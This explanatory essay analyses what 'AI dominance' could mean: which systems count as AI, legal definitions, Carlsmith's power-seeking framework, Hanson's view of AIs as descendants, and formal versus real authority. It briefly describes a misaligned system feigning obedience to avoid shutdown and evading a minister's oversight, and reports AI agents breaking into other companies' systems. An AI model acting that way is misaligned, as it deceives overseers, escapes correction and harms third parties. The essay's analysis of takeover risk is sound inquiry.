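# What "a future dominated by AI" means: which systems count as AI and what kinds of power are meant

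## What it means to say AI will dominate the future

People who write about the long-run future often predict that artificial intelligence (AI) will dominate it. Roughly, they expect that machines, or minds that are largely machine, will one day hold most of the power in human society or in whatever society follows it. AI dominance means that AI systems hold most of the power in a society or in the world, whether or not the result is good and however they gained that power. The prediction matters because people rely on it when deciding what to research and what to fund.

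In *What does a future dominated by AI imply?* (2022), the philosopher Magnus Vinding objected to an inference he had noticed among altruists who work on the risks of AI. They moved quickly from the premise that "the future will be dominated by AI" to the conclusion that the best way to prevent bad outcomes is technical safety research aimed at fast takeoff. Technical safety research is scientific and engineering work on making AI systems behave as intended. A fast takeoff is a rise from roughly human-level AI to far superhuman AI within days to months.

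Vinding granted that his conceptual points probably contradict nobody's stated position, and he did not call this view the most common in the field or an unreasonable one. He worried about the unstated picture behind the words. He suspected a sort of collective availability heuristic (the habit of treating whatever comes easily to mind as likely), in which people repeat one family of scenarios until they no longer notice its assumptions. He quoted nobody making the inference, so his essay is weak evidence about how many people make it, but the logical point holds even if very few do.

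An inference is valid when its conclusion cannot be false while its premises are true. Suppose that AI comes to dominate over three hundred years, through many thousands of separate systems, none of them far ahead of the rest. The premise is then true, and research aimed at a takeoff lasting weeks will have prepared for an event that never happened. The bare premise settles neither which systems are in power, nor what their power consists of, nor how fast they got it, nor how many of them there are. To reach the conclusion, someone has to add premises like these:

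1. The AI in question will be trained software, which safety researchers can hope to shape.
2. That software, and not the people who run it, will hold most of the power.
3. It will gain that power in a fast takeoff.
4. Few enough systems will matter that safety techniques worked out in advance can reach them.
5. Work on those techniques now will reduce the risk of a bad outcome more than the same effort spent elsewhere.

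Anyone who believes all five premises has a respectable argument. But the added premises already imply the original one, so the argument no longer needs it. The fifth is a claim about the value of a research programme, which no forecast about who will be in power could establish.

"A future dominated by AI" is a loose enough phrase that people with very different futures in mind can agree with it. The people Vinding had in mind might reply that it is shorthand and that everyone in the conversation knows what it stands for. That is surely true sometimes, but shorthand works only among people who share the full meaning. A broad claim is also easier to accept than a narrow one, so a group risks winning agreement on the broad claim and then treating it as agreement on the narrow one.

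### What a complete claim has to specify

Vinding notes that both "AI" and "dominated by" can mean many things in the phrase "a future dominated by AI". Under "dominated by", he separates how much power there is from how its holder uses it. Dividing the phrase a little further gives six things that a complete claim has to specify.

A claim that AI will dominate the future has to specify which systems count as AI. Most readers will think of software made by machine learning, such as today's language models. Vinding also counts brain emulations (computer simulations of particular human brains, detailed enough to think and act as those people would) and humans who have gradually rebuilt their own brains with implants and gene technology.

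The meaning of AI domination also depends on who holds the power. An AI system may make decisions on its own account, or it may carry out the decisions of a person, a company or a state. These two cases could look identical to the public, since the same machines could be running the same government ministries in both. The power may also belong to one holder or to millions.

Anyone who says AI will dominate the future also needs to say which kind of power they mean. Power can mean the capacity to achieve a wide range of goals, or the ability to make people do what they otherwise would not. A system that could design any medicine but that nobody had to obey would have a great deal of power in the first sense and none in the second.

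The amount of power can also vary, from a bare majority of the power in a society to control limited only by physics. The holder may have acquired it by force, by lawful grant or by slow accumulation, over a short or long period. They may then exercise it through elections and courts or through orders that nobody can appeal.

The table fills in the six components twice. Both cases are invented, and they are deliberately far apart.

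| Component | A seizure within weeks | An electorate over centuries |
|---|---|---|
| Which systems | One program made by machine learning | Billions of brain emulations and heavily enhanced people |
| Who holds the power | The program, which its makers no longer control | The citizens, with one vote each |
| What kind | The capacity to do nearly anything, and command over everyone | Mainly the capacity for large common projects; the law restricts power over others |
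| How much | All of it | Most of it; people with unaltered brains keep a minority of the votes |
| How acquired | By force, within weeks of passing human ability | Lawfully, as people choose one by one to copy or alter their brains |
| How exercised | By command | Through elections, courts and a constitution |

Someone who predicts today that AI will dominate the future could claim to have been right in either world, but almost nothing that would help with the seizure would help with the electorate. The outcome of the seizure depends on the program's goals and on whether its makers could have stopped it. In the world of the electorate, there is no single program to correct, and the hard questions are constitutional, such as whether a citizen who makes a thousand copies of herself should get a thousand votes.

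Some readers will object that an electorate of enhanced people is not AI. That position is reasonable, but it depends on a definition of which systems count as AI, and the original sentence did not give one.

Most of the components can vary independently. For example, the program in the table's middle column might have received its power by statute, over decades, and still ruled by command. Even with only two possible answers to each of the six questions, there would be 64 combinations. Some make little sense, such as a ruler with unlimited control that courts can overrule, but many remain. More than one combination could also exist at once. As Vinding points out, different kinds of AI could hold power in different ways in different regions, especially if civilisation spreads through space and its parts lose contact.

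### Dominance by AI and dominance in AI

American officials use nearly the same words to mean something else. Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), which President Donald Trump signed on 23 January 2025, made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". Here the dominant party is a country, and AI is the field in which it leads, much as naval dominance is a country's lead at sea. The order takes its definition of AI from an existing statute and does not define dominance.

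The Trump administration's AI Action Plan, released in July 2025, opens by saying that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI. It says that whoever has the largest AI "ecosystem" will set the world's standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. These opening lines are reproduced in *Noteworthy* (2025), an annotated edition by researchers at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan*, on the AI.gov website, refers to economic and "security" benefits instead. Dominance in this sense is something like a leading share of an industry and the influence over technical rules that comes with it.

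A country can have all of that while AI systems hold no power. Every advanced chip and model could be American, and people could still make every important decision. AI systems could also come to hold most of the world's power when no country led in building them. If AI systems took power from everyone, the US government would lose its power too.

The two senses can support opposite policies, since the goal of national dominance in AI is a reason to speed up development and the risk of AI itself dominating is a reason to slow it down. In December 2025 Trump signed a further order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). Its stated policy is to enhance American AI dominance through a "minimally burdensome" national framework, on the ground that the country can win only if companies are free of cumbersome regulation. Hindustan Times' *After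 White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* reports that in 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for developers to pace their work on new models and raised loss of control over AI as one of the problems.

Trump also wrote in the December order that leadership in AI would promote American "dominance across many domains". The country still dominates here, but it does so through AI and in areas beyond the AI industry. This comes closer to what writers on the long-run future discuss, because it raises the question of whether power exercised through AI belongs to the AI or to its user.

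The government was still using the phrase well into 2026. A Department of War (2026) memorandum of 9 January has the heading "Accelerating America's Military AI Dominance". In June, the Federal Register published *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order mostly about cybersecurity that refers to "our global AI dominance".

On 29 September 2026 Trump signed an order, published on the White House's page *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), that requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI", as far as the law allows. Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* gives the full text. Agencies need not revise earlier presidential actions, as MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* noted,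 so the older orders still use "AI dominance".

Newer official texts mostly refer to leading and winning. The front page of the government's SI.gov site, *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, repeats the claim that whoever builds the largest ecosystem will set the standards, but doesn't use the word "dominance". Trump set up a Super Intelligence Force in October to ensure that America "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence". The change in wording may or may not be deliberate, but the idea is still that of one country ahead of its rivals, as it was in January 2025.

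### The basic vocabulary

The renaming has made "superintelligence" harder to use as a technical term. Croxton (2026) observed in *'Super Intelligence'* that the word already had a technical meaning. Tech Times' *Trump's 'Super Intelligence' Rebrand Creates A Bigger AI Problem* (2026) defines it as hypothetical machines that exceed human abilities across a broad range of tasks. Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* gives a stricter definition, under which the machines exceed human abilities in every cognitive domain.

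The September order attaches the same name to everything that the statute counts as AI. Business Today summarises the statute as covering any machine-based system that can, for objectives set by humans, make predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence real or virtual environments. A spam filter would seem to qualify. The order gave the president's science adviser 60 days, until 28 November 2026, to propose a new legal definition. In late November Trump said that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates public companies, would soon make the name mandatory, though The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026) included no details from either the commission or the White House.

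Trump promoted the new name at the United Nations on 22 September. The next day, Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reported that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar wanted to ban superintelligence, meaning one type of AI. Under the executive branch's definition, the ban would also cover spam filters. Writers on AI dominance use the older, narrower meaning.

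Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches humans across roughly the full range of cognitive work, though people disagree about exactly what qualifies. The terms AGI and superintelligence describe a system's abilities, not its power. A machine with the abilities of an ordinary person might have as little influence over the world as most ordinary people do.

An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as running programs, sending messages or buying things, with little step-by-step direction. Agents are central to the more alarming versions of AI dominance because software probably couldn't hold power in its own right without acting. They can also do things nobody asked for. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both reported that their agents had broken into other companies' computer systems.

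Misalignment is a mismatch between what an AI system in effect pursues and what its designers or users intended. It differs from incompetence because a misaligned system may be extremely good at achieving the wrong goal. When technology executives agreed on voluntary standards with the White House in October 2026, they accepted independent auditors who would assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended, which amounts to checking for misalignment. A system can be misaligned but have too little power to be more than a nuisance, and a well-aligned system could still come to dominate if people chose to hand it the government and it ran things as they wished.

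An AI takeover is the transfer of most power from humans to AI, and AI dominance is the condition that results. Some authors use "takeover" only for a seizure of power against human wishes. By that definition, if people voted an AI into permanent office, AI would dominate without a takeover. The similarly named "fast takeoff" is a rapid growth in AI abilities, and humans might still be in charge after one.

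Human disempowerment means that humans lose power they had, or would otherwise have had, whether or not an AI gains it. If a dozen people used obedient AI systems to rule everyone else, nearly all of humanity would be disempowered, but AI would not dominate unless we counted the systems, rather than the dozen people, as holding the power.

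## Which systems count as AI

To work out how much power AI holds in a future society, we must first decide which systems count as AI. Vinding counts three kinds: trained software, brain emulations, and enhanced humans whose intelligence has become mostly artificial. Some people would include all three. Others would include only the software, or the software and the emulations, depending on their reasons for excluding the rest.

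### Three categories of AI

Trained AI software, which includes language models and the agents built on them, already exists. Developers start with a program that contains many adjustable numbers, often billions, and an automatic procedure changes the numbers until the program does well at a task such as predicting the next word of a text. Nobody writes the finished program's rules by hand or copies them from a brain.

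Engineers would make a brain emulation differently. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes a process in which researchers record the activity of a living brain, preserve and slice the brain after death, trace the connections between its cells, and build a working model from the data. The report distinguishes this from a simulation, which only has to match the outputs of the thing it models, whereas an emulation has to produce them through the same internal causes, at some chosen level of biological detail. Its example of a simulation is a language model trained on one person's diary. The model might imitate her style and opinions very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary left out, it would probably make one up. An emulation of her brain would either retrieve the memory or report that there was none.

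Nobody has emulated a human brain, and it is doubtful whether anyone has emulated a fly's. In March 2026 the startup Eon Systems announced that it had connected a model of a fruit fly's brain, with more than 125,000 neurons, to a simulated body. The company hopes to do the same for a mouse within two years and eventually for a human, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. Later that year the research institute HHMI Janelia released a wiring diagram of a male fly's central nervous system, and people began posting videos of virtual flies playing computer games. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, replied that "we have not uploaded flies". Most of the demonstrations whose source he could find did not run the full loop from sensation to movement. The Beat Saber fly had been overtrained on a single music track and made little use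 of visual input.

Brain emulation is held back mostly by a lack of data. Zanichelli and colleagues reported that, as of 2025, no method had recorded more than 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain at once with enough precision to detect each firing of each cell. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* estimates that the first emulation of a human brain is decades away, but within its readers' lifetimes. Emulations therefore hardly matter to a claim that AI will dominate by 2035, though they could matter a great deal to a claim about the next three hundred years.

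Enhanced humans begin as ordinary people. Vinding's list of ways to upgrade them mixes two senses of "artificial". An implant moves some thinking from living tissue to hardware. Gene technology keeps the tissue but changes its design, so a heavily edited brain would be artificial in that somebody designed it, but natural in that it consists of living cells. Vinding imagines these people staying in power as they are upgraded. The world would then end up being run, without any takeover, by something that people today would call mostly artificial intelligence.

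He added that there are surely more categories. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, mention brain organoids, which are small pieces of brain tissue grown in a laboratory, and neuromorphic systems, whose hardware imitates the layout of a nervous system.

### What the system runs on

Lawmakers have mostly defined AI by its substrate, the physical material that does the computing. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input what predictions, content, recommendations or decisions to produce. The European Union's AI Act uses almost the same words, which the European Commission's *Article 3* page gives in full. The Act adds that the system "is designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy". The 2026 amendments did not change this definition, as the consolidated text in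 Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* shows.

Neither text mentions emulations, but the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) explain each element of the Act's definition in enough detail to apply it to one. Suppose a company emulates a lawyer and rents her out. She runs on machines. She meets the autonomy condition because she works with some independence from human intervention. Her advice and decisions are outputs that can influence the world.

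Inference is the doubtful element, and the Commission treats it as indispensable. It recognises two kinds of techniques that enable a system to infer: machine learning, and older methods that reason from knowledge encoded by experts. The emulated lawyer's abilities come from neither in any ordinary sense, because she learned the law at university and the engineers copied the result. Someone who wanted to exclude her could also cite the Commission's treatment of physical simulations. Under the guidelines, a weather model that uses machine learning only to speed up a traditional physical simulation is not an AI system, and an emulation is also a physical simulation, of processes in tissue.

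Neither argument looks strong. The engineers would have to fit the emulation's parameters to recordings of a brain, and the Act's recitals count deriving a model from data as inference. The Commission excludes the weather model because its learning improves only its computing performance and does not change how it makes decisions, whereas an emulated lawyer would change her mind after losing a case. She is very probably an AI system under the Act and more simply one under the OECD's wording, although the Commission's guidelines are not binding and only the EU's Court of Justice could settle the question.

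The enhanced human is harder to classify. Her implant may well be an AI system. Whether she is one depends on how literally we take a remark in the Commission's guidelines that "machine-based" covers "biological or organic systems so long as they provide computational capacity". The Commission presumably meant computers made from living cells, but an unaltered brain provides computational capacity too, so the phrase taken by itself would make every human machine-based. The consultancy Conclusion warned in *A closer look at the EU AI Act* that the wording could blur the line once people connect their brains to AI.

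Other parts of the Act suggest the opposite. They treat an AI system as something that a provider develops and puts on the market and that a deployer uses, and providers and deployers are people, companies or public bodies. A woman who uses her implant at work is clearly its deployer. Once the implant has taken over the last of her brain's functions, she no longer fits that role, because the deployer and the system would be the same thing, and the Act has no obvious category for a citizen who is also a product.

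The great advantage of classifying systems by substrate is that an inspector can usually check it. But it puts the emulated lawyer in the same class as a spam filter, which the Commission gives as an example of an AI system, and in a different class from the living woman whose memories she has. The legal definition also excludes a chess program that searches through moves using hand-written rules. These results are not faults in a product-safety law, which only needs to identify the products it regulates, but the definition was never meant for measuring who runs the world.

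### What the system can do

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith asked in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) what abilities a system would need before its pursuit of power could threaten all of humanity. He settled on a combination he calls APS (advanced, planning and strategically aware).

A system has advanced capabilities if it outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring real power in today's world, such as scientific research, military strategy, hacking or persuasion. It counts as planning if it uses a model of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. It is strategically aware if that model is about as good as a human's at representing the effects of gaining more computing power or being switched off. AlphaGo, the program that mastered Go, plans well but isn't strategically aware, because it has no model of anything beyond the board. A language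 model that writes a superb business plan on request doesn't count as planning, because it isn't choosing the plan to advance an objective.

In 2022 Carlsmith thought that existing systems lacked planning, strategic awareness or both, but that judgment now looks dated. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that by May 2026 the evaluation group METR had found that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model could complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take a human expert about three hours. It is hard to see how a program could do that without something close to planning, although Carlsmith warned that people have a poor record of inferring from a task that a system must have the mental ability a human would use for it. The result is not evidence either way about strategic awareness.

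Carlsmith was writing about AI systems, so he assumed they were artificial. Without that assumption, his test groups systems differently from Vinding's categories. A faithful emulation of an average bookkeeper would make plans and would understand power as well as most people do, but would not outperform the best humans at anything on the list. Ten thousand emulations of leading scientists, running much faster than living brains, would qualify as a group, and a heavily enhanced general might also qualify. The spam filter, the only system here that everybody agrees to call AI, fails every part of the test.

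The test therefore identifies systems worth worrying about but does not determine whether they are AI. Carlsmith would probably accept this, since he says the need for extreme caution in creating agents much more intelligent than we are would apply in similar ways to new biological agents, human or otherwise.

The Forecasting Research Institute defines AGI so that a panel can later judge whether forecasts about it came true. The system must be commercially available. In every mainly non-physical occupation, it must be able to outperform a 90th-percentile professional, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks. Running it may cost at most five times as much as the equivalent human labour. In the institute's survey of April and May 2026, the median expert gave an 80% probability that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists.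 If that happens, the median expert expects it around 2050.

This definition is excellent for its purpose but strange as a way to decide which systems could dominate. An emulation for hire could satisfy it, but an enhanced human could not, because she sells her work and is not herself for sale. A superintelligent program that its developer kept in its own data centre would not qualify, because it would have no customers, even if it already ran the country. The definition also includes no test of planning or objectives, so the experts' answers concern the work that machines could do and would be the same if every machine obeyed its owner.

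### Where the mind came from

Matthew Barnett pressed Carlsmith for clearer terms, and Carlsmith suggested, as a first attempt, that an AI takeover is any scenario in which AIs that don't descend directly from human minds end up with most of the power or resources. He explicitly excluded brain emulations, so a world run by them would not count as an AI takeover, even though emulations are software.

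Excluding emulations makes most sense as a rule about values. An emulation starts with the original person's values, whereas the goals of trained software depend on how its training went, which is why people worry about misalignment. This reason has limits, since an emulated tyrant would keep his values too. Human descent at best keeps a mind's values within the wide range that humans have shown.

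Much also depends on the word "directly". A language model learns from the writing of millions of people, so in a loose sense it descends from all of them. Zanichelli and colleagues draw a distinction that could keep the criterion from applying too broadly. The diary model copies what a mind produced, while an emulation copies the mechanism that produced it, and only copying the mechanism would count as direct descent.

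Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish between whether a model is an emulation and whether it is a faithful one. A model could meet their minimum standard for an emulation and still behave unlike the person whose brain it copies.

Bradley and Saad describe a difficult case for the criterion, though they invented it to make a point about the ethical treatment of AI. A company of the 2080s builds an emulation called Emma from the brain scans of thousands of volunteers. Many of her parameters start at the average across the volunteers' brains, and the result is incoherent. After processing equivalent to several million years of biological thought, her mind resembles that of someone dreaming. She needs another million or so before she can think coherently. The company then tests her in fake environments. Whenever she makes a choice the company dislikes, it erases her memory, adjusts her parameters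 and tests her again. This goes on for about ten million subjective years, or just under two calendar years.

Emma's architecture resembles that of a human brain, and her makers based her first version on scans of human brains, so she counts as human-descended. But the company selected her values, through a process much closer to training a language model than to raising a person. If human-descended minds are exempt because they bring human values with them, Emma doesn't qualify. Exempting them for ancestry alone would let a company build a workforce with any goals it liked and truthfully deny that AI had taken over.

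A system's descent is also hard to verify in practice. It is a fact about the system's history, so no test of its behaviour can establish it. An inspector would have to trust the builder's records.

### Whether AIs are humanity's heirs

The economist Robin Hanson, who worked as an AI researcher from 1984 to 1993, thinks every advanced AI counts as a descendant of humanity. His August 2023 essay in Quillette, *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children*, calls future human-level AIs "literally our descendants". He defines genes as whatever parts of a person code for the behaviour of that person and their descendants, and argues that for at least the last ten thousand years most human genes in this sense have been in culture rather than DNA. Developers are giving AI systems human tendencies such as humour, friendship and respect for law, because they want systems that can live among people. When those systems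 help to build their successors, they will tend to pass these tendencies on.

He concludes from this that people who fear AI as they would fear an alien invasion are applying an instinct about rivals to their own offspring. Evolution, he argues, has made living things wary of rivals who exist alongside them but indulgent towards their descendants, even strange ones. He compares people with this fear to someone who wants to ban people from leaving Earth because those who settle space will one day outnumber those who stay.

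In a later blog post, *Who Are Your "Descendants"?*, Hanson defended the word "descendants". He argued that Darwinian selection in general favours things that tend to cause similar future things with a similar tendency, and that those future things are descendants in the technical sense. He accepted that this definition also covers novels, computer viruses, and the pebbles that a kicked pebble knocks in the same direction.

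Calling AIs our descendants is not very persuasive by itself if the definition also includes pebbles. Hanson seems to recognize this, because he also ranks descendants by how much they deserve to be indulged. The most deserving inherit more features from us, most need our support, do the least harm to our other descendants, and are most likely to spread widely. He expects advanced AIs to rank well. His argument then depends on how much AIs will inherit from us and whom they will harm, and his opponents also have views on both questions.

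Readers of the blog post raised several objections. One wrote that very few evolutionary biologists would accept such a stretched use of "descendants". The same reader made a better point, that people care about their biological descendants because of instinct and tradition, and nothing obliges them to care in the same way about anything else the word can cover.

A more substantial objection is that digital minds could become more alien to us than our human descendants could. Whatever culture our descendants invent, they will invent it with human brains and emotions, which limits how alien it can become. Digital minds have no such limit by default. Their designers may also want them to differ from us, for instance to enjoy work that no human would tolerate, and can edit their values far more directly than anyone can edit a child's. Human minds have already produced terrible values, which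 makes the limit on human variation less comforting, but this doesn't show that the values of digital minds would vary no more widely.

Hanson also concedes in his analogy that once people on Earth and people in space both exist, each side might reasonably promote its own interests. The same would be true once humans and human-level AIs coexist, and only then could AI dominate anybody.

Hanson's view changes what dominance by AI would mean, but not which systems count as AI. AI could hold nearly all the power in the future he envisions. He would describe this as a succession within the family, in which humans lose power roughly as parents do.

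### Whether an AI could be one of "us"

If AIs might be humanity's heirs, they might also count as part of humanity. Sauchelli's *Artificial Intelligence, Personal Ontology, and Existential Risks* examines who "we" are when people warn that AI could wipe us out. Writers on the subject often define "humanity" more broadly than they seem to. The philosopher Toby Ord includes any new kinds of moral agents that we might give rise to. The philosopher Hilary Greaves sees no cause for concern if evolution gradually turns our successors into a different species.

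Sauchelli compares two families of theory about what a person fundamentally is. According to animalism, each of us is a biological organism. According to the psychological approach, each of us is a mind, which lasts as long as there is enough continuity in things like memory, intention and character. Most people have intuitions that favour both. They might well answer "a human being" when asked what they are, but many feel that in a brain transplant the person goes where the brain goes.

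Under animalism, no digital system could be one of us, however intelligent or kind. If all humans died and only such systems remained, humanity would be extinct. Under the psychological approach, the answer depends on what minds require. If consciousness needs living tissue, digital systems are still excluded, though a superintelligent creature with the right biological parts might qualify. If consciousness depends only on how a system is organised, as functionalists believe, an AI could be one of us. If only such AIs remained, we would not necessarily be extinct, even though *Homo sapiens* would be.

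The approach can also add disasters to the list of existential catastrophes. If our survival consists in continuity of memory, an event that broke everyone's chain of memories would count as one, even if every human body stayed alive.

Functionalism explains how an AI could be the same sort of thing as a human, a conscious mind with memories and plans, but that doesn't seem to be enough to make it one of us. An intelligent octopus from another planet would also be that sort of thing, and few people would say that humanity lived on if such octopuses killed everyone. A mind would seem to need some connection to us as well as a resemblance. Sauchelli acknowledges that it is difficult to find a conception wide enough to include our descendants and narrow enough to exclude a dangerous AI. Explaining the connection leads back to descent and the argument over how direct it must be.

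Sauchelli doubts that AI systems, at least current ones, could be some of us. He is not yet convinced that the laws of nature allow the relevant sort of consciousness in digital form. He adds that an AI might deserve moral recognition anyway, as some animals do.

"AI holds most of the power" and "humanity has lost most of its power" are different claims about dominance. A functionalist could accept the first and deny the second.

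### People who become machines by degrees

Suppose a device replaces 1% of a woman's original neurons every year with artificial ones that do the same job. After a year she is a human with an implant. After a century she has no biological neurons left and runs on the same sort of hardware as an emulation. No single year's replacements seem able to turn a human into an AI, yet a criterion based on substrate would classify her as one by the end.

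Philosophers have discussed puzzles like this since antiquity, usually by asking how many grains of sand make a heap. Heaps exist even though they have no sharp boundary. Legislators could pick a threshold, as they do for adulthood. They could also count her as AI by degrees, so that 30% of her power belongs to AI in the thirtieth year, although it is unclear what it would mean for 30% of a vote to be artificial.

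Either method requires a decision about what to measure. Suppose a man's brain is untouched, but an implanted language model does nine tenths of his reasoning. He is entirely human if we measure by neurons, but mostly artificial if we measure by the reasoning done. Vinding's wording refers to people's intelligence, not their tissue, which suggests that the man belongs in the third category. But someone who consults the same model on a phone all day might then belong there too, since the only difference is where the device sits.

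Under Carlsmith's definition, the woman who changes gradually never becomes an AI, because she descends from a human mind at every stage. This result is harder to reconcile with some theories of what a person is. Sauchelli imagines a ruined environment in which people can survive only by gradually replacing everything except the upper parts of their brains or their nervous systems with non-biological material. An animalist must say that we would go extinct if everyone underwent the procedure, because the original organisms would not survive so much change. Sauchelli suspects that many people who worry about existential risk would disagree, and it is hard to imagine the patients agreeing.

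### Firms, states and teams of agents

Most power today belongs to groups. In a footnote, Carlsmith counts any agent-like system made up "in central part" of human agents as human, with examples ranging from nations to parent-teacher organisations. He treats these groups differently from AI because human abilities limit them and human values guide them, in ways that would not hold for a corporation with no humans in it. He doesn't mean that such groups are harmless.

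"In central part" is clear enough for a firm with ten thousand employees and some accounting software. But suppose the firm shrinks to fifty employees and a hundred thousand AI agents, and the fifty mostly approve what the agents propose. The firm is then almost entirely artificial by headcount but entirely human by legal authority. Under the middle position, its classification would depend on whose judgment shapes what it does. That is the right criterion but very hard to measure. It also raises the question of whether the power belongs to the software or to the people in whose name it acts.

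Software can form a collective without any humans. Carlsmith describes a company that automates its chief executive's job with several programs. One proposes plans, another predicts their effect on earnings, a third predicts whether human judges would find them legal and ethical, and a fourth divides the chosen plan into tasks. None of these programs has the goal of running a company, but together they plan with strategic awareness, so the combined system can be an APS system even though no single program is one.

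Someone who looks for AI dominance by examining one program at a time could therefore miss it. But it would also be a mistake to count a million agents with different owners and conflicting instructions as one AI just because there are so many of them.

### The same world under different criteria

As an invented example, suppose someone could measure power in a future society and found that trained software held 40% of it, brain emulations 25%, enhanced humans 20% and unenhanced humans 15%. Assume that each system or person holds its power in its own right, and that dominance means holding more than half of the power.

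| Criterion for AI | Whose power counts | AI's share | AI-dominated? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does not descend directly from a human mind | Trained software | 40% | No |
| Runs entirely on machines | Trained software and emulations | 65% | Yes |
| Has mostly artificial intelligence, however it came about | Trained software, emulations and enhanced humans | 85% | Yes |

Two observers could agree on every fact about this society and still disagree about whether AI dominates it, because they define "AI" differently. We can't get a figure from Carlsmith's capability test without knowing how much of each group's power belongs to systems that pass it.

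The human share also depends on the definition. It is 60% if emulations and enhanced people both count as human, 35% if only enhanced people do, and 15% if neither does. Defining both AI and humans strictly creates a problem because 45% then belongs to neither group. Trained software holds 40% and unenhanced humans hold 15%, so AI doesn't dominate, yet humans have lost control. A speaker can then alarm an audience by quoting the 15% or reassure it by quoting the 40%.

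Borderline cases can also change the result. Suppose minds like Emma hold 15 of the emulations' 25 points. If the descent criterion requires human values as well as human ancestry, those points move to AI, raising its share from 40% to 55% and changing the verdict in the first row. If 12 of the enhanced humans' 20 points belong to people who still do most of their thinking with living tissue, the 85% in the last row falls to 73%.

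Suppose that unenhanced people who hold 10 of their group's 15 percentage points of power get implants that do most of their thinking. They keep their jobs, property and votes, and nothing else changes. AI's share of power under the broadest criterion rises from 85% to 95%, even though nobody has lost power to anyone else.

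## Whether the AI or its users hold the power

Suppose two countries' governments run on the same software, which drafts the laws, divides up the budget and directs the drones, while a president in each country gives formal approval. In the first country, the president decides what she wants and the software works out how to achieve it, so people run the country through AI. In the second, AI runs the country, because the software decides what to do and the president approves it when she can't think of a better plan.

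A foreign ambassador could spend years in both capitals without learning which president was still in control. The orders would look the same, because software drafts them in both countries. Both presidents might seem equally satisfied, since someone who always accepts advice will usually approve of the results. The best evidence would be an open disagreement between president and software, but that might never happen, or somebody might hide it. A president who had lost control would have good reason to hide it, and one who was fully in control might blame the software for unpopular cuts. A misaligned system that expected people to switch it off would have reason to keep looking obedient. Even the software's complete records would help only if an inspector could work out from them what it would do in a new situation.

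### Formal and real authority

Economists have studied a smaller version of this problem in firms. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguished formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. A chief executive may have the right to choose which factory to build but approve whatever her engineers propose because they have studied the options and she hasn't.

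Their model has a superior, who holds the formal authority, and a subordinate. Each tries to find out what the available projects are worth. The superior succeeds with probability E, and then picks the project she likes best. The subordinate succeeds with probability e. If only he succeeds, he proposes his favourite and she accepts it, because some of the other projects are disastrous and she can't tell which. If both fail, they do nothing. The subordinate therefore has real authority with probability (1 − E) × e.

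Suppose a minister forms her own view of 40% of the contracts she signs, and her staff understand 70% of them. The staff then have real authority over 0.6 × 0.7, or 42%, of the contracts. Software later replaces the staff and understands 98% of the contracts, but they now arrive so fast that the minister forms her own view of only 10%. The software has real authority over 0.9 × 0.98, or about 88%, of the contracts, although the minister's legal powers have not changed.

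The model also explains why she might stop checking. Let B be the value to her of getting her favourite project, and let α be the probability that the subordinate's favourite is also hers. Finding out for herself is then worth B × (1 − α × e). That comes to 0.65B with staff who share her preference half the time, but only about 0.07B with software that shares it 95% of the time, which may be too little to justify an evening's reading. The more capable and better aligned an adviser is, the less reason its superior has to check its work. But she can only act on her own estimate of α, so misaligned software that seemed to share her preferences would escape scrutiny just as easily.

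In Aghion and Tirole's model, the subordinate has preferences of his own, but software may have no real preferences. If a program ranks bids by weights that its developer chose, much of the real authority belongs to the developer. Finding that a minister approves everything her software proposes therefore shows that she isn't making the decisions, but it doesn't show who is making them.

### Albania's AI minister

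An AI can also hold an official title while people make the decisions. On 11 September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented a cabinet that included a program called Diella. He promised that decisions on public tenders would pass from the ministries "into the hands of Diella", according to bne IntelliNews' *Albania names world’s first AI-generated minister as Rama unveils fourth-term cabinet*. Diella had started earlier that year as a chatbot that helped people use e-Albania, the government's online portal.

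Diella had a minister's title but no formal authority. DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025) reported that President Bajram Begaj approved the cabinet four days later without listing Diella as a member, and that his decree made Rama responsible for creating and operating the virtual minister. The constitution requires every cabinet member to be a natural person. On 18 September the government showed parliament a video in which the avatar described itself as constitutional, but the legal expert Sokol Hazizaj told DW that an AI minister has no basis in the constitution.

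Diella doesn't seem to have had real authority either. The IT specialist Besmir Semanaj called it "just a chatbot" in October 2025. In February, *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania* (Shehu, 2026) reported that he still saw no public evidence of an autonomous decision-maker. A year after the appointment, journalists at the Balkan Investigative Reporting Network concluded that Diella's part in tenders remained unclear. According to El País' *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción*, Reida Kashta, head of the Public Procurement Agency, told them that the project was still in development and its technical specifications were barely finished.

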